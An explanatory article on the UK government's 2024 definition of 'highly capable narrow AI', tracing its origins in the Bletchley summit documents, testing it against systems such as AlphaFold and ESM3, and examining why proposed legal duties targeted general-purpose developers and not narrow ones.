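# "Highly capable narrow AI" in the UK government's 2024 response on AI regulation

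## The 2024 policy paper and the origin of its three categories

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to a public consultation, sorted the most powerful AI systems into three categories, one of which was "highly capable narrow AI". Box 1 defines these systems as "foundation models that can perform a narrow set of tasks", normally within one scientific or technical field such as biology, with capabilities that "match or exceed those present in today's ...". The government expected such models generally to show superhuman ability at their tasks, meaning results above the human benchmark.

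A foundation model is a machine learning model, trained on very large amounts of data, that its developer or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The other two categories in Box 1 are highly capable general-purpose AI and agentic AI. Highly capable general-purpose models do a wide variety of tasks and, like those in the narrow category, match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Agentic systems competently complete long tasks of many steps and can use coding environments, the internet or narrow AI models as tools. The distinction between general-purpose and narrow systems mattered in practice because the government made a case for future legal duties on developers of the former but, for the time being, not on developers of the latter.

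### The white paper of March 2023

The three categories were a late addition to British policy on AI. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament. A white paper sets out a British government's policy proposals. The 2024 response to it has the same main title.

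In the white paper the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own remits:

- AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably
- the people concerned should be able to find out how a system is used and, as far as the context requires, how it reaches its decisions
- systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- it should be clear who answers for a system
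- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

The principles had no statutory force at first, though the government expected to place a legal duty on regulators later to have regard to them. It decided against a new AI regulator, arguing that a cross-sector body would bring complexity and confusion and would probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators. Instead, it proposed central support functions inside government to monitor risks across the economy and keep the regulators' work coherent.

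These choices were based on the idea of context-based regulation, under which the state regulates the uses of AI and writes no special rules for the technology itself. The government promised not to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". For instance, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk even when the machinery belongs to critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter regulation than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The government applied the same reasoning to foundation models, arguing that summarising a long article and giving medical advice carry very different risks, even if one model does both.

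A scheme like this has little need to classify models. In the white paper, the government defined AI by two traits, adaptivity (a system learns patterns from data and may develop abilities that its programmers did not envisage) and autonomy (some systems make decisions without a person's ongoing control). Because it was not writing blanket rules for particular technologies, it saw no need for "rigid legal definitions". The white paper does mention a specialist scientific model, built by the UK-based AI company DeepMind, that could predict the structure of almost every protein known to science. The government listed it among the opportunities of AI, alongside breast cancer screening and farm robots.

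### What the response added

DSIT published the response on 6 February 2024 as Command Paper CP 1019, after a 12-week consultation on the white paper. The UK government kept the white paper's five principles and repeated that, for the large majority of AI systems, regulating use works better than regulating specific technologies. But it now made an exception, setting out a case for future binding requirements on "the small number of organisations developing highly capable general-purpose AI ...".

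Placing duties on some developers because of what they build requires defining which models count, and the government began to do so in Box 1. It presented the three categories as a step towards "a proportionate regulatory approach" to the risks of the most powerful systems. The white paper had explained "proportionate" as avoiding unnecessary or disproportionate burdens on businesses and regulators. On that reading, the categories were meant partly to keep new duties away from most of the industry, as well as to aim them at a small part of it. Box 1 has no legal force, and its wording is tentative. The government wrote that it "currently" distinguished between the three types, and it conceded that rapid progress makes AI hard to define.

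*UK Government Develops Its AI Regulation Framework*, a commentary on the response by the law firm Ropes & Gray, contrasts the risk-based categories of the EU's AI Act with the British ones, which are based on capability, with risks covered under a separate heading. This choice is significant for narrow AI because, on the wording of Box 1, a model enters the category by performing well enough, whether or not anyone could do harm with it. A few months before the response, the government had included narrow systems in its discussions of advanced AI only if they were dangerous.

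### Narrow AI at the edge of the summit

The vocabulary of Box 1 goes back to the government's AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI", held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a briefing by another law firm, Bristows, much of the summit's focus came from a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities might severely threaten public safety. Bristows noted that this definition covers general-purpose models, not narrow ones.

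For the summit, the British government kept the words "highly capable" in its definition of frontier AI but removed the reference to danger. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time this meant mainly large language models from a few companies, partly because compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, was so expensive. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, reported that the compute developers used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. It put the total cost of developing the most capable models in the tens of millions of pounds and forecast a rise to hundreds of millions or even billions.

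The narrow AI category came from the summit's scope document, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government first published it on 25 September 2023 and was still revising it on the eve of the event. The summit was to focus on frontier AI but also cover "in some cases specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities". The government's two main concerns were misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It thought these harms would come mostly from frontier AI, and in a small number of cases from very specific narrow systems.

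The government included narrow AI because, it wrote, nobody could be sure "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems" would turn out to be. More specifically, it worried that general systems might create risk by using narrow ones as tools. This idea remains in Box 1, where narrow AI models are among the tools of agentic AI.

In the scope document's glossary, the government defined narrow AI as AI that performs a single task or a narrow set of tasks and does not automatically apply what it has learned to anything else. In the body of the document, it also used the phrase more loosely, for the risks of AI in particular use cases. A general chatbot that answers questions for a bank's customers has a narrow use, but the model underneath does not fit the glossary's definition. In Box 1, the government chose the sense in which the model itself is narrow.

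### The discussion paper's exclusion

The UK government's discussion paper of 25 October 2023 covered narrow systems in less detail. It excluded "powerful narrow AI systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3" because they do a smaller variety of tasks. AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, AlphaFold is its predictor of protein structures, and DALL·E 3 is an OpenAI model that makes images from written descriptions.

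The word "powerful" distinguishes AlphaGo and AlphaFold from the examples of narrow AI in the same paper's glossary, which are chess and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The paper thus recognises a group of specialist systems much more capable than ordinary narrow AI, but it doesn't name the group and mentions it only to exclude it.

The discussion paper excluded narrow systems from its own coverage, although a third law firm, Allen & Overy, wrote in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that the government had excluded narrow systems such as DALL·E 3 from the scope of the summit. A diagram in the paper places two groups inside the summit's scope: frontier AI, and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, for which the UK government gave models for bioengineering as the example. Low-risk narrow systems and foundation models below the frontier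 fall outside. Even the paper's own exclusion was incomplete, since its discussion of the misuse of science covers specialist biological tools, including AlphaFold2. The paper also states that it does not represent government policy.

The diagram includes general-purpose models because they are at the frontier of capability and narrow models because they are dangerous, with no minimum for how advanced a narrow model must be.

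### From leftover to category

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, which they took to include "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The standard of matching or exceeding the most advanced models of the time comes directly after these words, and the sentence is ambiguous about whether it applies only to general-purpose models or also to narrow ones. On the wider reading, the declaration contains an early version of the test that Box 1 later set for narrow AI, with the added condition that the AI's capabilities could cause harm.

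The government itself linked the summit to the response. In November 2023 it launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body inside DSIT that tests advanced models. AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave AISI a remit covering general-purpose models and narrow AI with "high potential for harm", and noted that this matched the scope of the summit. It acknowledged that people dispute the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI", and said the government intended to define terms more clearly before its response on the white paper. Box 1 appears to be the result of that intention.

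Judging by the wording, the government seems to have taken its definition of highly capable general-purpose AI almost word for word from the summit's definition of frontier AI. It then adapted the same sentence for highly capable narrow AI, changing "wide variety of tasks" to "narrow set of tasks", adding biology as an example field, and keeping the comparison with the most advanced models. The scope document had allowed for a few dangerous exceptions, and about four months later the government gave them a named and defined category.

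The definitions in Box 1 differ from the earlier documents in two ways. First, the definition of narrow AI omits the condition of harm, which had accompanied the term in the scope document, the diagram, the declaration and AISI's remit. The government still had danger in mind, since the introduction to the same response gives the example of a drug-discovery model that someone might misuse to create harmful compounds. Second, Box 1 defines both general-purpose and narrow systems as foundation models, whereas in the summit's glossary frontier models were only "most often" foundation models. This fits narrow AI awkwardly, because a foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks. The government explained neither change in Box 1, and both may simply follow from writing the two definitions to one pattern.

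The response's glossary also has no entry for narrow AI or its developers, though it has one for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Three days after the response, on 9 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024), a part of DSIT, used the new name with the old condition. In setting out its approach to testing, it counted among advanced AI systems "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains".

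## What the definition covers, tested on examples

Box 1 defines highly capable narrow AI as a foundation model that performs a narrow set of tasks and has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The government expected such models to have superhuman skill only "generally", so a model could do worse than the best human experts and still qualify.

Highly capable general-purpose AI can perform a wider range of tasks than highly capable narrow AI. The UK government expected general-purpose models to range from novice to expert level, with only some showing superhuman performance. It did not specify how many tasks separate a narrow model from a general-purpose one. The definition says that narrow models "normally" work within one field, so a narrow model could work across several. The definition of agentic AI is looser than either, since an agent need not be a foundation model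 or match the most advanced models.

### How a foundation model can be narrow

Because the response's glossary makes adaptability to many tasks part of what a foundation model is, a narrow one looks like a contradiction.

The white paper suggests one possible solution. In a passage that the government quoted again in the response, it states that foundation models can serve as a base for building more specific models. On this view, a narrow model is made by specialising a broad one. GPT-4b micro, a protein model that OpenAI described in 2025, fits well because it began as a scaled-down version of the general model GPT-4o and was then trained mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, much as language models do. But many protein models are trained only on biological data and are not built from a general-purpose model. The passage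 also leaves open whether a model built on a foundation model is itself a foundation model.

The glossary entry is about what a model can become after further work, while Box 1 is about what it can do. A range of tasks can also be wide within one field but narrow compared with the range across all fields. Developers might adapt one protein model to predict structures, sort mutations or design enzymes, but these tasks all belong to protein science. Researchers already use "foundation model" for models limited to one field. In *ProCyon*, Queen, Calef and Zitnik (2024) use the term for their model of proteins' observable characteristics. The government did much the same, perhaps unintentionally, when it cited a paper on a "foundation model" that works from images of the retina as evidence that highly capable AI is changing how doctors identify disease.

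So the contradiction is mostly one of drafting. But the clause still excludes a system built for one job that nobody can readily adapt to others, however powerful it is. The government was not fully committed to this exclusion. In Box 2 of the response, it noted that highly capable systems could be based on some other technology, "both today and in the future".

### Which models are the most advanced

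The comparison with "today's most advanced models" is fairly clear for a general-purpose model, since in February 2024 those were the best large language models. The government did not say whether a narrow model should be compared with other specialist models or with general-purpose ones.

The glossary helps a little by defining capabilities as both the range of tasks a system can perform and its proficiency at them. No protein model can match the range of a leading chatbot, so comparing the two on both measures would leave the narrow category empty. Comparing them on protein tasks alone would have set too low a bar in early 2024, when even a mediocre specialist model could predict a protein's structure better than a chatbot. The most workable reading is that a narrow model qualifies if it does its own tasks as well as any other AI model, specialist or general.

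If "today" in the definition means the day on which someone applies it, a model can drop out of the category without changing. Protein structure prediction shows how quickly this can happen. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested several predictors on 3,532 artificial proteins, 391 of which were known to bind to their targets. The predictors were scored on how well they ranked the binders above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, scored 0.55, and the newer ESMFold2 scored 0.61. ESMFold2 comes from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that recruited the team of the protein-AI company EvolutionaryScale, as Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports. The lead is modest and comes from one test, on a task AlphaFold was not originally built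 for, but on a strict reading of Box 1 it puts AlphaFold 3 behind the most advanced models at that task.

A moving standard suits the government's aim of addressing the most powerful systems, because ordinary systems would soon reach any fixed score. But a model could drop out of the category when a better one appears, while its potential for harm has not fallen. Reading "today" as February 2024 would avoid that problem, though the category would then keep growing as the technology improved.

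### Agents and the other two types

Box 1 separates the first two types by breadth and the third, AI agents, by how a system works. So a general-purpose model that plans a week of research and runs software along the way belongs to two types. The glossary entry for AI agents doesn't depend on breadth either. Its examples include sending emails and instructing physical equipment, which a system could do in one field or many.

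Classifying models separately from whole systems makes the overlap less important. An agent is often a system in which a general model directs other software, including the narrow models that Box 1 counts among its tools. Each model keeps its own type, and "agentic" describes the whole system. The government never wrote that a system could belong to only one type. The three types therefore work adequately as descriptions, but they can't be used to sort every product into a single category.

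### Four systems put through the definition

The first three test cases are AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, chosen because the UK government named them as powerful narrow AI in its 2023 discussion paper. The fourth is ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024. It works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together and can generate new proteins. The table's verdicts are as of February 2024 for the first three systems and as of release for ESM3.

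| System | Foundation model? | Narrow set of tasks? | Level with the most advanced models? | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | Yes, one board game | No, later programs overtook it | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Doubtful | Yes, protein structures | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| DALL·E 3 | Yes, in common usage | Yes, but not in one field | Yes | No agreed benchmark |
| ESM3 | Yes | Yes, protein science | Probably, at protein design | Probably, but hard to measure |

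AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It is the clearest example of superhuman skill in the table, but it is also the example that most clearly falls outside the definition in Box 1. DeepMind built it only to play Go and had stronger programs by the end of 2017.

AlphaFold is harder to classify. DeepMind built it for one task, and it learned from far less data than a large language model does. But protein designers use versions of it to predict which of their designs will bind, and DeepMind adapted it into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. Whether these uses amount to a "wide range" of tasks depends on how finely one counts them. Calling AlphaFold superhuman is also a little odd, because no one can predict protein structures by eye with any accuracy. Scientists determine them through laboratory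 experiments that can take months or years, so there is no human score in the ordinary sense to compare with AlphaFold's.

DALL·E 3 meets the first clause of the definition because image generators were counted as foundation models at the time. *Foundation models in the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), for example, lists image generation among the capabilities of foundation models. DALL·E 3 produces only images, but their subjects range so widely that it is hard to name the "specific field" it belongs to. It can still qualify because the definition says only that such models "normally" work within one. There is also no accepted test of whether it draws better than a human illustrator. DALL·E 3 fits the wording of Box 1, but it does not much resemble the example from biology that the government gave there.

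ESM3 fits the definition best. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* calls it a foundation model and uses it as one, combining it with a general language model to explain what a protein probably does. ESM3 also works only within biology. The only real doubts are about how it compares with other models, since AlphaFold 3 had come out a month earlier and was better at predicting structures, and about the lack of a human benchmark.

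Of the government's three examples, only DALL·E 3 clearly meets the conditions the government wrote a few months later. The definition seems to fit adaptable scientific models much better than it fits the famous single-purpose systems that most people would call narrow AI.

### General models at the laboratory bench

By late 2026, general models were doing a good deal of the work in protein science, in two different ways. In early 2024, people could reasonably assume that a system with superhuman skill in the field would be specialised.

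The first is to operate the specialists' tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes an attempt to have its general-purpose Claude models design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding in this way. Claude received a protocol of about 16,000 words, roughly a third of it scientific guidance, and a budget for rented computing. Over one or two days, with no human input into any design decision, it chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran open-source protein models to generate candidates, and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as the typical success rate.

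On RBX1, a target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Claude failed completely on another target, maltose-binding protein. Specialist models did much of the technical work throughout. Shanehsazzadeh reports that ten structure generators contributed designs and that one specialist program, SolubleMPNN, wrote the sequences for 1,133 of them. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, describes the arrangement as layers in which generalist models plan, specialist models predict and design, and automated laboratories measure. This case fits easily within Box 1, because Claude is a general-purpose model acting as an agent and the protein models are its narrow tools.

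The second way is for the general model to do the designing itself, which is harder to fit to the definition. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, that its GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences with only reasoning and ordinary code. The laboratory evidence is more mixed. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialist models then supplied the sequences and chose the candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 bound (10.9%), and 18 of those 35 were for a single target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, had reported 19%, but the experiments differed, so the comparison is only rough.

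A second experiment went better. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. But this was an easier problem, because the starting proteins already bound their target.

OpenAI also ran tests entirely on computers. On a benchmark for building proteins around a fixed structural feature, an internal research model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 came slightly below RFdiffusion. At fitting small molecules into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist DiffDock-L 50%, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The same summary notes that the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task that made AlphaFold famous, and that memorised data may have raised some of the scores. RFdiffusion was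 also no longer the newest specialist, as Claude had been using its successor, RFdiffusion3, three months earlier.

### Products that belong to several types

The companies' commercial products are harder to classify than their experiments. OpenAI calls GPT-Rosalind its specialised model for life sciences research, which makes it sound like highly capable narrow AI. It stays within one broad field, but it reviews literature, plans experiments, analyses data and reasons about chemistry and genomics.

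OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 kinds of research task in one benchmark, and reports no advantage on the other five. On one RNA prediction task, the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. This meets the superhuman expectation for that task, but only on a generous reading, because the model had ten tries. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later version that adds the agentic coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, so the product now works as an agent on a wide range of tasks within a narrow field.

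Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Science, a research workbench that connects a general model to laboratories' own data and software. In July 2026, Basecamp Research made its EDEN models for designing antibiotics and choosing vaccine targets available through the workbench (Basecamp Research, 2026). The EDEN models are still separate, narrow models from another developer, although a scientist using them may only ever talk to Claude.

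Box 1 refers to the tasks a model "can perform", but the government did not specify whether that means everything the model is able to do or only what its developer allows. Anthropic, for example, withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 because of the risk of misuse. If only permitted tasks count, the same model could be broader for an approved laboratory than for everyone else.

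Some research models are designed as hybrids. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, combines proteins and ordinary language in one model, with the stated aim of replacing separate models for separate tasks.

Models still differ in breadth. GPT-6, for example, can draft a contract, while ESM3 can't. But breadth no longer shows which models can do specialist work, because a general model may now have skills that once required a narrow one. If the definition's comparison with "today's most advanced models" is made task by task, specialist models will no longer meet the definition once a general model overtakes them in their field. OpenAI's results don't prove that this has happened in protein design, where the best evidence still involves specialist tools. If it does happen, highly capable narrow AI will shrink to the tasks at which general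 models still lag, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence.

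## Why new duties were proposed for general-purpose systems and not for narrow ones

Section 5.2 of the response contains the UK government's case for placing binding duties on the developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. It depends on the same contrast between broad and narrow systems as the definitions in Box 1, and comes down to four premises:

1. General-purpose systems work across many sectors, so they do not fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator.
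2. Their developers have the least clear legal responsibilities.
3. These systems carry some of the greatest potential risk.
4. Existing rules mostly apply to the organisations that deploy or use AI, and those organisations may be badly placed to find or fix a fault in the underlying model.

The government concluded that any new duties should fall on the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models.

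The government's main worry about breadth was that a single fault could cause harm in several sectors. It gave the example of an AI system that supports automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the system's outputs were biased and nobody could easily tell, people might suffer discrimination in both services. The government conceded that some regulators can already enforce existing law against the developers of such systems, but it thought many would struggle to.

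To decide which developers to cover, the government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change as the technology advanced. It would start with two rough measures, the amount of compute used to train a model and capability benchmarking. Benchmarking here means testing models in particular risk areas to see where high capability brings high risk. The government thought the two measures together predicted a model's abilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being. Developers above the thresholds might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in a set way, or meet standards of corporate governance.

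Training compute is a poor indicator of how capable a narrow model is, because such a model can excel at its one task after far less training than a leading chatbot needs. Capability tests could in principle identify a dangerous narrow model, but the government proposed them only for general-purpose models.

Even for general-purpose systems, the government argued for legislating later. It would do so only if existing safeguards and legal powers proved inadequate and it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures. It also wanted to be sure that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the case for legislation but feared that the government's approach would cause unnecessary delays.

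### Paragraph 67 and Box 2

In paragraph 67 of section 5.2, the UK government wrote that highly capable narrow systems are within the general regulatory framework, but "may require a different set of interventions" if they have potentially dangerous capabilities. It considered them "more likely than general-purpose systems" to be effectively regulated by an existing regulator. It planned to keep gathering evidence on whether their specialised nature called for a different approach. In Box 2, it added that it might later need to give new responsibilities to developers of narrow systems as well, because of new technology, different risks, or further analysis of who should be accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

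The white paper's principles were non-statutory, so including narrow models in the framework did not give regulators any power over their developers that they did not already have.

The comparison with general-purpose systems also sets a low bar. The government had just argued that existing regulation covers those systems badly, so regulators could cover narrow systems better and still leave serious gaps. In paragraph 67, the government gave no example of a narrow system that a regulator already supervised effectively.

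The government also did not claim that narrow systems were safe. Paragraph 67 looks more like a decision to deal with general-purpose systems first, and there are practical reasons for that order, although the government did not state them. A handful of large companies built the leading general-purpose models, and the government was already dealing with them. Seven had published their safety policies at its request before the Bletchley summit. Narrow scientific models come from universities, non-profits and small firms as well as large companies, and corporate governance rules written for the developer of a leading chatbot would suit few of them.

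But a large number of developers can also be a reason for legislation. Elsewhere in the response, the government warned that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable systems.

In its plans for 2024, the government again put general-purpose systems first. It promised an update on new responsibilities for their developers by the end of the year, but set no date for any findings on narrow systems. Two other plans might have covered narrow systems. The government would discuss "highly capable AI systems" with experts that summer, here omitting the word "general-purpose", and would continue to work with regulators to review gaps in their powers.

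### Can an existing regulator reach the developer?

Whether an existing regulator covers a narrow system depends on what that regulator has power over. Many British regulators supervise the products, services or workplaces of a particular field. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, for example, authorises clinical trials and licenses medicines, so it can keep a dangerous drug off the market no matter how the manufacturer found the molecule. The government feared that someone might misuse a drug-discovery model, but such a model is not a medicine and would not ordinarily count as a medical device. The agency therefore has no general power over someone who trains one or publishes it online.

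The government's premise therefore works better for accidents than for misuse. If a model suggests a toxic compound to an honest drug company, laboratory tests and trials should reveal the problem before the drug goes on sale. But someone who wants a toxic compound will not apply for a licence. Criminal law may still apply to that person, and the UK government was reviewing how well the law covered crimes that involve AI. But prosecuting the user doesn't oblige the developer to test the model beforehand or restrict access to it.

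The government had noticed a similar difficulty with general-purpose systems, and illustrated it with a fictional case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, and the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, who files a discrimination claim. The software company had built the tool on a foundation model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. The law commonly holds the last organisation in the chain liable, here the accountancy firm. In limited circumstances it may also hold the software company liable, but the foreign developer, whose model introduced the bias, is one step further up the chain.

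This case appears in the discussion of general-purpose systems, but the same problem would arise with a narrow one. If the foreign company had trained its model only to judge job applications, Ms Smith would have had just as much trouble holding the company responsible.

No single regulator covers all the sectors that a general-purpose model affects, and regulators generally find it easier to act against those who use AI than against those who develop it. A narrow model largely avoids the first problem because it normally stays within one field, but its developers are still harder to act against than its users.

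The law firm Cooley wrote in *UK Government Sets Out Approach to AI Regulation* that the context-based approach may fail to deal with risks that arise at the point in the supply chain where companies develop foundation models, and that the government meant any new duties to "fill the gap". Box 1 defines highly capable narrow AI as foundation models too, so by the government's own definitions the gap also exists for these systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that existing regulators would struggle to "reach" the relevant organisations, and that smaller companies could bear an undue burden as a result.

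More than two years later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar view of AI in general. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems. It thought that large technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their products. Its examples include facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, neither of which needs a general-purpose model. Such tools may fall well short of "highly capable", and the committee was concerned with rights such as privacy and equality, not with weapons. Still, its findings are evidence against assuming that a regulator will have power over the developer of a specialised system.

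Open publication makes the problem harder, because a developer who lets anyone download a model may never know who uses it. The UK government planned to explore policy options for open release, but described the models it had in mind as "highly capable, general-purpose, and open access". Many of the specialist protein models that laboratories use are also open.

The government's only answer to such doubts was that it was still gathering evidence. That was defensible in February 2024, since it did not yet want to legislate even for the systems that worried it most. It is less convincing as a lasting position, because the government did not explain in paragraph 67 who would collect the evidence, when they would report, or what finding would justify new duties.

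### Wider testing than the proposed law

Potentially harmful narrow models were outside the government's plans for legislation but within the remit of its AI Safety Institute (AISI), which counted them as advanced AI in its paper of 9 February 2024. AISI was also well placed to produce some of the evidence that the government had promised three days earlier to gather.

In practice, AISI's early methods for choosing which models to test favoured general-purpose ones. AISI lacked the capacity to test every model, so it chose those most likely to have harmful capabilities, based partly on training compute and how accessible a model would be. Selecting by compute would tend to exclude narrow models, though selecting by accessibility could include some that their developers had published openly. AISI intended to develop better estimates in time.

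AISI's first published results on biology came from language models, whose accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The same document describes tests of image generators, which the government had called narrow in 2023, but these were tests for social stereotypes. AISI published only part of its results, so it may have examined specialist scientific models without announcing it.

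AISI could not make up for missing legal duties because it was not a regulator, relied on companies agreeing to work with it, and left release decisions to them.

### UK measures from 2024 to 2026

The next British initiative, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, explicitly excluded narrow systems. The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and 16 companies promised to assess their models for severe risks and publish their safety frameworks. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which, as at Bletchley, means general-purpose AI. Google signed, but its promises did not cover AlphaFold 3, which its DeepMind laboratory had announced the same month.

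The Conservative government lost the general election of July 2024, several months before its update on general-purpose systems was due. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The word "handful" suggests that Labour had in mind the same few developers as the Conservatives, although the wording does not strictly rule out narrow AI, as the best protein model might be the most powerful in its field.

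Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI* that the new government later told a Commons committee it would consult on a law for the small number of organisations developing "the most powerful frontier AI systems". In British usage, that phrase excludes narrow models. The government also planned to give AISI a statutory basis, which could have strengthened the testing of narrow systems, but only if the law had kept AISI's wider remit.

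*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommended a bill that dealt only with the safety of frontier AI and built on developers' voluntary commitments. Parliament would leave most technical details, including thresholds, to a competent authority. Officials could then have adjusted the thresholds fairly quickly, but covering narrow systems would probably have required Parliament to change the law's purpose.

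The duties proposed for general-purpose systems had not become law by 18 November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. By then the government had abolished DSIT, the department that had committed to gathering evidence on narrow systems.

In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, nevertheless said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan reported that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also announced plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Two of the three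 types in Box 1 therefore featured to some extent in current policy. The statement does not mention narrow systems, though the plans for agents could affect them if an agent did harm by using a specialist model as a tool.

The government's most substantial legal proposal of the autumn was a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper dates the amendment to 19 October and says it is meant to help understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring (*UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describing broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

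On Smith's account, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company or data centre used its model. That test depends on who relies on the model, not on how general the model is. It might therefore cover the developer of a specialist system that forecasts demand on an electricity grid. It would probably not cover the developer of a protein design model that only research laboratories use, however dangerous the model's capabilities. Much also depends on later rules, since the government intended to follow the amendment with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

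Proposals from members of Parliament were broader. An amendment to the same bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow ministers, as a last resort in an emergency, to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. It defines an AI system as one that can infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, digital content or recommendations. A protein structure predictor running in a data centre would fit that definition. But the power would not require a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

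The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to proposing the kind of duty that paragraph 67 had left open. Its report began by contrasting frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, with tools that perform a specific task, and most of the gaps it identified concerned powerful general models. But one of the five approaches the committee thought might be necessary was a statutory duty on "AI developers" to prevent harm, and that term, read literally, includes developers of narrow systems.

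On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The last includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which applies as much to a drug-discovery model as to a chatbot. But the practical steps on AI models again concern frontier systems and the companies that make them, and the announcement does not mention narrow AI.

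The government seems to have stopped using the term "highly capable narrow AI" much earlier. No government document later than AISI's paper of 9 February 2024 is known to use it.

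## AI tools for biology as the hardest case

The UK government used biology as its example of a field for highly capable narrow AI. Biology is a good test of the idea that existing regulators can deal with such systems, because few fields have stricter rules. If the idea holds in any field, it should hold in this one. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive enforces the law on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and developing a biological weapon has been a specific crime since 1974.

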